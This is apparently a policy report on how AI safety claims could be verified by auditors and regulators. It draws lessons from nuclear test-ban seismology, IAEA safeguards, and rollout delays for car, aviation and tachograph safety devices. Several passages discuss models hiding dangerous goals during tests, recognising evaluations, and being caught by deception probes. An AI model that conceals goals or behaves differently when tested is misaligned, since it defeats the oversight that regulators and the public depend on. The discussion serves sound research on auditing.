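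AISI and Anthropic used a simpler arrangement for the July incident. A few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked with versions that left out sensitive details. They also shared the transcripts with METR for a separate review. The arrangement worked because both organisations wanted an explanation. A developer under suspicion might share less, and a regulator would need the power to choose who sees the unredacted transcripts.

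### METR and Anthropic's risk reports

METR's work in 2026 tests how much access improves an audit. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August, Anthropic published its own risk report, arguing that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

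This was a light review, based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers could test whether Anthropic's argument held together, but not whether the underlying facts were right. Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but this important finding rests on examples that appear only in the internal version. Outsiders cannot examine those examples and have to trust METR's judgement.

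On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. METR used this access to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That conclusion would have been hard to reach from the public report alone.

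However, the deeper assessment is harder for the public to check than the light one. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it listed as much as it could of what it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

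For this reason Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and companies could copy safety methods that work. A regulator could get part of this benefit without publication by giving the unredacted evidence to a second, independent team and comparing the two teams' conclusions.

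### Can testing behaviour ever be enough?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that laws have started to require assurances that behavioural tests cannot provide. A model that hides a dangerous goal during every test produces the same results as a model without such a goal, so more tests of the same kind would not distinguish them.

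Researchers reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and judged how much access an auditor would need to check the safety claims in each. In all seven of their main examples, they found at least one claim that auditors don't now have enough access to check. California's SB 53 did worst. In their view, it kept the claims about catastrophic risk from SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, but dropped the means of checking them. Singapore's AI Verify did best because many of its requirements can be broken down into specific tests.

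Their remedy is to look inside the model. Researchers can, for example, fit a simple formula called a linear probe to the activity of a network's units to recognise a state such as deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, teams competed to find a model's hidden objective, and those with tools for examining its internals did much better than the team without access to the data. Auditors usually cannot do this because they lack access to the weights and internal activity.

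Access alone would not let an auditor vouch for a model. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with those error rates would raise about ten false alarms for each deceptive response it caught. Researchers also train probes on known examples of deception, and a new model may deceive in a different way. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

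Clean test results can't prove that a model has no hidden goal, but a regulator rarely needs proof. To hide a goal perfectly, a model would have to recognise every test and never slip, and the models in AISI's inquiry often slipped in what they wrote. Clean results are therefore some evidence, as long as a model that hid its goal imperfectly would probably have failed the tests. That evidence gets weaker as models get better at recognising tests, so a regulator that accepts it now may have to stop accepting it later.

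### Using imperfect tests

Regulators can already rely more on a failed test than on a passed one. If a model attacks strangers in a realistic simulation, the auditor has shown a problem, however the model would behave in other settings. A law could require developers to explain or fix such failures while giving a pass no legal weight as proof of safety. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are often good enough for narrower questions, such as whether a model treats two groups of people differently or has a specific ability.

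Testing can continue after release too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviours of an earlier Anthropic model emerged only during monitored use inside the company. A new 24-hour review before wider internal use was too short to reproduce long tasks well. The institute would keep tests before release but rely more on gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation. That approach catches a failure only after it starts, which is acceptable for a reversible mistake but much less so for an agent that could copy itself elsewhere or help release a pathogen.

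Cotra doubts that formal auditing should come first. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra would have outside teams investigate open questions as scientists do, and write standards once there is more evidence. Some auditing can proceed alongside this research. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the filters it promised, because that doesn't require a theory of how models acquire goals.

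### From a few evaluators to a profession

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The point about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic grants METR's access and can withdraw it. Legislation could fix this by giving auditors the right to enter premises, see records and publish findings.

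Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators include expertise and financial independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. An evaluator could meet these criteria and still be lenient in the hope of being invited back. METR checked Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary. Unpaid work also depends on donors and cannot easily grow to cover every large developer. Governments could instead charge developers a fee and let the regulator choose the auditor, so that no company pays its own auditor directly.

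Good auditors are scarce, and many people with the right experience work for the companies they would have to examine. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of those companies, says that outside assessments can supplement internal expertise but cannot replace a developer's own safety work. That is reasonable, since an auditor who visits for two weeks can't do the work of a permanent safety team. A regulator therefore has to audit the team's methods as well as the model.

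No agreed standard exists yet for deciding who is qualified to audit a model, and the official technical standards that EU law relies on are still to come. One practical way to accredit auditors would be to plant a dangerous behaviour in some of a set of models and see which ones the candidates flag. This would test their methods directly, but it would be expensive, because each planted behaviour needs its own training and examiners would need new models once candidates could memorise the answers. An auditor who found the flaw in ten out of ten such models would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that their detection rate is above about 74%, and only for flaws like those the examiners thought to plant.

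## How long did it take to verify nuclear agreements?

Seismologists took about ten years to learn to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, while governments took 38 years, from 1958 to 1996, to agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. The time spent on research can therefore be separated from the time spent on politics. In a second case, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), governments began with limited methods and improved them after a serious failure.

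The table combines dates from three histories: *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) and *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), whose author took part in the events it describes.

| Date | Research and testing | Law and negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| September 1957 | First underground test to contain all its radioactivity | |
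| July–August 1958 | Conference of Experts in Geneva | |
| October 1958 | | Test-ban talks begin |
| 1959 | Project Vela, a US research programme, begins | |
| August 1963 | | Limited Test Ban Treaty, which leaves out underground tests |
| July 1974 | | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which caps their size |
| July 1976 | Group of Scientific Experts founded | |
| 1984 and 1991 | The group's first two worldwide trials | |
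| August–September 1988 | Joint Verification Experiment | |
| September 1990 | | US Senate consents to the 1974 treaty |
| January 1994 | | Talks on a comprehensive treaty begin |
| January 1995 | Third worldwide trial begins | |
| September 1996 | | UN adopts the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |

### An explosion or an earthquake?

A nuclear test in the air spreads radioactive debris, and one in the sea makes a sound that carries across oceans, but a test buried deeply enough can be detected only by the seismic waves it produces. The first such test, Rainier, had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. Richards and Zavales note that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves of similar size.

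Rainier was still the only example when the Conference of Experts met on July 1, 1958. The experts accepted one method, called "first motion", for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first wave should lift the ground at some stations and lower it at others.

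The number of stations depended on the smallest test that governments wanted to catch. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. The conference settled on a British design with 160 to 170 stations, which was supposed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, an estimated 20 to 100 a year. The day after the conference closed, President Eisenhower (1958) announced that enforcing a ban "would be technically possible".

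That confidence lasted about four months. In January 1959, American negotiators reported that new underground tests had produced weaker signals than expected, and that the system's limit was closer to 20 kilotons than five. An American physicist also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large cavity might weaken its seismic waves by a factor of up to 300.

Experts from both sides met again in November 1959 to examine the new data, and Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they drew different lines through the same few points:

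American: magnitude = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: magnitude = 4.2 + (2/3) × log Y

Here Y is the yield in kilotons, and each extra unit of magnitude means waves ten times larger. At one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the two sides' magnitudes differed by 0.55. The American experts concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as large as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet experts concluded that 3,000 were. Every scientist sided with his own country, including Americans who wanted a test ban. The formula seismologists were using for Nevada by 1981 gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the American and Soviet values.

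### Project Vela and the fall in detection limits

The United States responded to the setback by paying for research. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national support. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and Barth reports that funding rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. Much of it went through Project Vela, run by the Defense Department's research agency. Vela paid for a network of about 125 standard stations, most of them abroad. Its researchers also showed that placing instruments in deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against background noise.

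Some results were discouraging. In December 1961, seismologists placed a three-kiloton test in New Mexico at a depth of about 130 kilometres, when its real depth was about 350 metres. The rules then being discussed would have counted the test as an earthquake.

First motion also proved unreliable, because noise often hides whether the ground moves up or down first. The method that replaced it compares the strength of waves that travel through the Earth's interior with that of waves that spread along its surface. If an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong interior waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times larger. Researchers published early evidence for this in 1963, too late to affect that year's treaty. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had the capability the United States had wanted in 1963.

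The next table converts magnitudes into yields using two formulas from their paper, 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y for the main Soviet test site, where colder rock transmits seismic waves better.

| Period | Capability | Magnitude | Yield in Nevada | Yield at the Soviet site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Lowest limit the US thought it could police | 4.75 | 10 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |
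| 1960s | Identification worldwide with the new stations and method | 4.5 | 5 kilotons | 1.2 kilotons |
| 1971 | Telling tests from earthquakes in Nevada | 4.0 | 1.3 kilotons | 0.25 kilotons |
| About 2000 | Detection in Eurasia and North America by the 1996 treaty's network | 3.25 | 0.15 kilotons | 0.025 kilotons |

The last row extrapolates the formulas to explosions much smaller than the tests they are based on, and it covers only detection, which is easier than identification. It also assumes that nobody muffles the explosion. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment judged that setting off an explosion in a cavity could weaken some seismic waves by a factor of 70. It found no credible way to hide a test above 10 kilotons. To monitor muffled tests between about one and 10 kilotons, the United States would need stations inside the Soviet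 Union and rules on large industrial explosions. Nobody could yet identify smaller muffled tests with confidence.

### Three inspections or seven?

By early 1963, the best-known disagreement was over how many suspicious events each side could inspect on the other's territory every year. The United States had once asked for twenty and now wanted seven, while the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both the seven and the three were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist.

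Vela data suggested that 10 to 15 seismic events a year in the Soviet Union would be large enough to matter but impossible to identify. Suppose there were 15, inspectors chose which ones to visit at random, and they always recognised a test when they visited one.

| Secret tests among the 15 events | Chance that three inspections find at least one | Chance that seven do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 47% |
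| 3 | 52% | 88% |

Three inspections might have deterred a government that feared exposure from conducting a series of tests, but even seven would probably have missed a single test. Seismologists could estimate the number of suspicious events, but they couldn't say how many secret tests would endanger the United States or what chance of being caught would deter Soviet leaders.

Within a decade, research had resolved most of the ambiguous seismic events the two sides were arguing about. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton nuclear tests. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number was about zero.

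Better seismology might not have been enough to produce a comprehensive ban in 1963. The two sides also disagreed about how to carry out inspections, and Richards and Zavales doubt that enough senators would have voted for a comprehensive ban even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on August 5, banned tests only in the atmosphere, space and the sea. It contained no verification system because each country could monitor those places with its own equipment. Over the next three decades, countries carried out more than 1,500 tests underground.

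### Sixteen years to ratify a limit

President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on July 3, 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations worldwide could detect an explosion of that size, but measuring its yield was difficult. Van der Vink and Paine explain that American estimates were uncertain by a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

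Part of the error came from using a formula based largely on data from Nevada, where hot rock absorbs seismic waves. When the United States tested an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave 300 kilotons. The formula overestimated Soviet tests for the same reason. In 1977, US Air Force advisers accepted that the estimates needed correcting but recommended only about half the correction the data supported. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to the 1988 *Executive Summary*, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, as did about as many American tests measured the same way.

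Much of the remedy was already known. If scientists combine Z independent methods, each uncertain by a factor K, the combined uncertainty is

K^(1/√Z).

Combining three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Data from a few Soviet tests of known yield would also have corrected the bias. The treaty required both sides to exchange such data on ratification, but the United States did not ratify it, so they did not exchange the data until June 1988.

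To measure the yield of nuclear tests, President Reagan's administration preferred CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. The Soviet government wanted seismic measurements, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reported. Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help resolve the dispute, and the governments agreed to try both methods together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

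The United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear test on its territory, in Nevada on August 17, 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988) and at Semipalatinsk on September 14 (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX measurements put the Nevada test's yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The US government said the test had complied with the treaty. The two countries then completed detailed verification rules, and the Senate consented to the treaty on September 25, 1990.

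Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay on officials who wanted to keep testing and exaggerated the flaws of seismology. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said some colleagues saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. CORRTEX works only where technicians have prepared for an explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test, and time spent on it did not bring a complete ban closer.

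### Building a network before there was a treaty

After a meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional conferences of experts would achieve little. They proposed a permanent group, and in response the disarmament conference in Geneva founded the Group of Scientific Experts on July 22, 1976. The group was to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data, although no comprehensive test ban treaty existed yet.

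Console describes three large trials. In the first, in 1984, stations mainly sent short summaries of their measurements. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged full recordings. The third ran from January 1995 to February 2000 and used a prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, with more than 50 countries taking part. Slow communications held back the early work. The telex lines of the 1970s carried only about 80 bits per second, while today's network sends 36 gigabytes a day.

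This preparation helped once governments wanted a treaty. Negotiators began work in January 1994, and the UN adopted their text in September 1996. The prototype centre's software then moved in stages to the treaty organisation in Vienna, the last in 2002. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts proposed in 1958, and other stations that detect sound in the air and sea or sample the air for radioactivity. The whole network had about 300 stations by 2025, according to NORSAR (2025), which runs the stations in Norway.

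The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to the encyclopaedia article of the same name.

### IAEA safeguards before and after Iraq

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. The agency adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, for small reactors, and soon extended them to larger ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their nuclear material, and in 1971 the agency approved a model agreement for those checks.

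Inspectors compared a country's records of its nuclear material with their own measurements, and used seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. These methods could show whether declared material was missing but were poor at finding undeclared material. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and part of the work had taken place at a site that inspectors regularly visited.

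The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993. It tested methods such as wiping surfaces and analysing the dust for traces of uranium, which can reveal unreported nuclear work. In May 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Each country has to accept the protocol separately.

### Where the time went

| Case | Research | Negotiation | Building |
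|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | About 10 years until seismologists could reliably identify tests (1957 to the late 1960s) | Nearly 5 years for the limited treaty; 8 to renegotiate checks on the threshold treaty (1982–1990); under 3 for the comprehensive treaty | 20 years of design and trials (1976–1996), then construction |
| First IAEA safeguards | Mostly adapted existing ways of measuring and accounting for material | 4 years to the first rules; 14 to the model agreement of 1971 | Country by country |
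| IAEA reform | About 2 years of trials (1993–1995) | About 2 years (1995–1997) | Country by country from 1997 |

These periods overlap, so adding them up would give the wrong total. After 1963, governments considered a comprehensive test ban only briefly, in the late 1970s, before returning to it in 1994. If they had resumed serious talks around 1970, they would already have had a reliable way to identify all but small or muffled tests.

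Governments reached some nuclear agreements before the methods to verify them were ready, and others after. In 1963 they banned only the tests they could already monitor. The IAEA's 1971 safeguards agreement came before the agency had a good way to find hidden facilities. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came before yields could be measured accurately, but the United States and the Soviet Union said they were observing its limit from 1976, long before they ratified it. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty came after the science was mature, although its monitoring network was unfinished. The IAEA's 1997 protocol came after field trials.

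### Which IAEA tools would work for AI?

Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. Krawec considers how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start, and discusses three in detail.

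| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments, sorted by country and company | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish incidents, use of compute and results of safety tests | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the chips and other equipment in a data centre | Low |

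The ratings depend largely on how much permission a tool needs. Independent researchers could start the database now, but a secret training run is unlikely to appear in it. The equipment list would give inspectors something to count, but Krawec rates it low because no international body can demand one. A national regulator could require such lists by law.

The IAEA's way of combining evidence may be easier to transfer to AI regulation than any single tool. Its analysts check a country's reports against inspectors' findings and other sources, looking for contradictions. A regulator could do the same with a company's chip list, its electricity use and its suppliers' sales records.

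### Where the comparison fails

Countries carried out about one underground nuclear test a week for thirty years, and stations thousands of kilometres away could record most of them. AI verifiers have to keep track of millions of chips, many of them at unknown sites. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but it produces no signal that would identify it from another continent. Afterwards, a developer can copy the model to a disk and delete the logs, leaving no residue like the uranium dust an inspector in Iraq could find in an empty building.

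Seismologists could also keep building on earlier results because the physics of earthquakes hasn't changed since 1958, whereas a power meter that works on one generation of chips may need new tests on the next. Legal limits on compute can also become outdated. The 150-kiloton threshold meant the same in 1990 as in 1974, but if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, a cap equal to today's largest run would be 4% of the largest run two years from now.

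Daley points out that some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that neither could win a war, while a government that expects to gain a lasting lead in AI may see little reason to accept limits.

AI researchers have one large advantage over nuclear researchers, which is that their experiments are quicker and cheaper. Vela planned to spend a year and $3.2 million on a cavity for a muffled test, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction. AI researchers can test a disguised training run on a few chips and repeat the test the same day. Rival governments could also run such tests together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear tests in 1988. In 1959, by contrast, Soviet scientists could dismiss the new data partly because American instruments had recorded them. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026)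 discusses how China and the United States could develop verification methods through research that both trust.

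## How long did safety devices and methods take in other industries?

Safety devices for cars and aircraft face delays that seismologists did not. Factories have to make the devices in large numbers, manufacturers can challenge the rules requiring them in court, and vehicles already in use may go without them until they are scrapped. The table covers five cases: the catalytic converter, which cleans car exhaust; the airbag; the system that warns airline pilots of a coming collision; the digital tachograph, which records European lorry drivers' driving time; and probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a nuclear plant is to have a serious accident.

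A "working demonstration" here means that a near-final version worked in realistic conditions, roughly level 6 or 7 on NASA's scale. "Near-complete coverage" counts everything in use, including old equipment. Numbers in brackets are years since the previous date.

| Case | First working demonstration | Legal requirement | First compulsory use | Near-complete coverage | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
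| Catalytic converter (US) | 1964 | 1970 (+6) | 1975 (+5) | about 1990 (+15) | 26 |
| Airbag (US) | 1971 | 1970 (−1) | 1998 (+28) | about 2013 (+15) | 42 |
| Collision avoidance (US airliners) | 1982 | 1989 (+7) | 1993 (+4) | 1993 (0) | 11 |
| Digital tachograph (EU) | no reliable date | 1998 | 2006 (+8) | 2024 (+18) | 26 from the law |
| Nuclear risk assessment (US) | 1975 | 1988 (+13) | early 1990s (about +4) | mid-1990s (about +3) | about 20 |

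The last airbag date is an estimate, which assumes that airbags spread through the fleet as slowly as converters did.

### Exhaust limits that no car could meet

A catalytic converter passes hot exhaust over a catalyst, a metal such as platinum that helps turn pollutants into harmless gases. Industry already used converters on mining machinery in the 1950s. Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, recounts that in 1957 the carmakers' researchers called them the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons from car exhaust, but warned readers not to expect them soon. The converters were noisy, bulky and slow to warm up, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

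In 1963, California passed a law that would make exhaust controls compulsory one year after the state certified that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964, the carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 model year. Independent suppliers that wanted to sell the equipment showed the state what was feasible, and in June it certified four of their devices, three of them catalytic converters. Two months later, the carmakers announced that they could have their own systems ready for the 1966 model year. Chrysler's relied on engine adjustments alone and cost less than the suppliers' devices. The other carmakers added an air pump, and their systems cost about as much as the suppliers' devices.

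The federal Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by 90% by 1975, and nitrogen oxide emissions by the same amount by 1976. Nobody yet knew how they would do this, according to the National Academies' *Co-evolution of Technology and Emissions Standards*. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could postpone the limits by a year if companies had tried in good faith and failed. To judge that, it needed to know the state of the technology, but a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing emissions research since 1969. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how the agency did its own assessments instead.

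Five carmakers asked the EPA for the extra year in 1972. Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, said its converter had lasted 25,000 miles, and later said it had lasted the 50,000 miles the law required. Ford objected that Engelhard had used unleaded petrol and a special oil that drivers could not buy, and had not followed the official driving cycle. The EPA refused the delay, four companies sued, and in February 1973 a court ordered new hearings. That April the EPA granted the extra year, but set interim limits that still gave carmakers a strong reason to use converters.

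The fuel had to change too, so the EPA required petrol stations to make an unleaded grade generally available by July 1974. In the 1975 model year, more than 80% of new American cars had a converter, up from none the year before. But older cars stayed on the road. In a study of how technologies spread through the American car fleet, Nakicenovic found that converters reached half of all cars by 1980 and projected that they would be almost universal by 1990.

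The speed of adoption depended on engineering and the fuel supply until 1975, and then on how quickly people replaced old cars. Litigation added about a year. The coverage figure overstates how many cars had working converters. Nakicenovic cites a claim that up to 40% of converters were defective, usually because owners had filled up with cheaper leaded petrol. The original hydrocarbon limit didn't take effect until 1980, and Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

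### The airbag's 28 years in dispute

John Hetrick, an engineering technician, patented an inflatable car cushion in 1953 and sent sketches to the three largest American carmakers, which never replied, according to HISTORY.com's *Federal legislation makes airbags mandatory* (2009). The federal government took up the idea in 1969. Its 1970 rule required cars to protect occupants without any action on their part, in front seats by July 1973 and in all seats a year later. A car would pass if a 30-mile-an-hour frontal crash did not cause certain injuries to a dummy.

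Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) report in *Innovation and Technology Policy* that Ford put airbags in test cars in 1971, and General Motors followed with 1,000 Chevrolets in 1973. General Motors then ordered 100,000 sensor systems but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags from 1974 to 1976. Both companies dropped the option, partly because of poor sales and partly because of doubts about whether airbags were safe for people sitting out of position.

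Meanwhile, the US rule on automatic restraints kept changing. According to a timeline from the LSU Law Center, President Ford's administration withdrew it, President Carter's issued a new one to apply from 1982, and President Reagan's withdrew that one in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government could not withdraw the rule without a proper explanation. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, then issued a replacement, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984), which required automatic restraints in all new cars from the 1990 model year. Carmakers could use automatic seat belts instead of airbags, and the requirement would lapse if states covering two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws.

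Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, when buyers had become more willing to pay for safety. According to *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208*, a 1991 law finally required airbags specifically, and by 1998 the requirement covered all new cars and light trucks.

Politics and litigation took up most of those 28 years. The comparison with the converter is unusually fair because both rules date from 1970 and applied to the same companies. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) attribute the different outcomes to how the agencies implemented the rules. Lee and colleagues, summarising the pair's earlier work, write that the EPA was more credible because it needed an act of Congress to postpone its deadlines, whereas the road-safety agency could postpone its own.

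Lee and colleagues think this explanation overlooks the engineering. Selling a first version of the airbag in 1974 did not mean that carmakers and their suppliers had solved the problems of a complex system. Their count of 6,357 car-safety patents suggests that the rules encouraged work on airbags even though the market came later. But patents measure inventive effort, so they can't show when an airbag was safe enough to require.

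### Collision avoidance and the problem of false alarms

After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, US airlines and regulators began looking for a device that would warn pilots of a collision if air traffic control failed. According to a history published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), two decades of designs did not work well enough. The first ones could not coordinate the two aircraft, so both pilots might climb and still collide. Later ones worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that they would give so many unnecessary alarms near busy airports that pilots would stop trusting them. They also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment.

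One lasting idea from this period was to measure danger in time:

time to closest approach ≈ distance / closing speed.

Two aircraft five nautical miles apart will meet in about 30 seconds if they are closing at 600 knots and in about 90 seconds if they are closing at 200 knots. A warning based on distance alone would therefore come too late in the first case or too early in the second.

In the mid-1970s, engineers got around the equipment problem by using transponders, the radio devices that most aircraft already used to report their positions to air traffic control. In 1981, three years after another fatal collision, the FAA chose this design for what became the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots, so that engineers could count its alarms before anyone acted on them.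 In a second trial in 1987, pilots could see and follow the warnings. United and Northwest then flew pre-production units for another 4,500 hours.

A third collision, near Los Angeles in 1986, led Congress to require the system. The FAA issued its final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), in January of that year. The rule set a deadline of the end of 1991, which Congress later moved to the end of 1993. Smaller airliners, with 11 to 30 seats, had until the end of 1995 to fit a simpler version that gives warnings but no instructions, according to the FAA (2012).

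Engineering and field trials took most of the time, and accidents determined when the law was passed. The rule applied to every large passenger aircraft in American airspace, and airlines had to install the system in the ones they already flew, so there was no long wait for old aircraft to retire. According to the FAA, an international mandate followed in January 2003, nine years after the American deadline.

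The system kept changing after it became compulsory. An update in May 1993 reduced nuisance alarms at low altitude. The FAA had expected that pilots would usually need to climb or descend less than 300 feet to avoid a collision, but they often went much further and disrupted air traffic control, so another version followed in 1997. After a mid-air collision over Germany in 2002, engineers changed the logic again, and the revised standard appeared in 2008. The FAA's safety studies found that the system would cause some near-collisions but reduce the total by more than 90%.

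### A recorder in the cab of someone who wants to cheat

European law limits how long lorry and coach drivers may work without rest. A tachograph records their driving time so that inspectors can check it later. Of the five cases, the tachograph is the closest to a meter on an AI chip, because it sits in a vehicle that belongs to the company under inspection, and both the company and the driver may profit from a false reading.

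The older analogue tachograph, compulsory since 1986, drew its record on a paper disc, which drivers found easy to falsify. Inspectors who checked a million vehicles in 2002 found about 70,000 frauds or attempted frauds (7%), according to the Chamber of Commerce of Maremma and Tirreno's *The tachograph*. The true share was higher if inspectors missed any.

The EU had already decided to replace it. A law of September 1998 required a digital recorder that stores the main data on a driver's memory card, according to the European Parliament's *Road transport* (1998). The technical specifications followed in 2002, and new vehicles had to carry the device from May 2006. A sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a recorder in the cab. The two work only as a pair, and the recorder logs any attempt to tamper with the cable or connect other equipment between them (Norwegian Public Roads Administration,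 *Digital tachographs*).

Tampering became harder but did not stop. Thales, which supplies this market, mentions drivers who used magnets and other simple tools to distort tachograph data. Encryption alone can't prevent this, because if someone makes the sensor misread, the recorder still receives the false reading with a valid signature. A chip's signed report would have the same weakness if its owner could make the counting circuit miscount.

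Regulators responded with further versions in 2011 and 2012, and then with a new law, *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014). In its opening recitals, the European Union acknowledged that experience had shown a need to improve both the technology and the checks. Under the new law, the recorder notes the vehicle's position at certain points in the working day, which inspectors can compare with the driving record. Inspectors can also check the recorder by radio for signs of manipulation, which helps them choose which vehicles to stop. New vehicles needed this "smart" tachograph from June 2019.

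Drafting specifications and preparing production took eight years the first time and five the second. Replacing the old recorders took longer. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) lists December 31, 2024 as the deadline for vehicles on international routes to replace analogue (paper-disc) and early digital recorders with the second smart version. Operators could therefore legally use analogue recorders across borders for more than 18 years after digital ones became compulsory in new vehicles.

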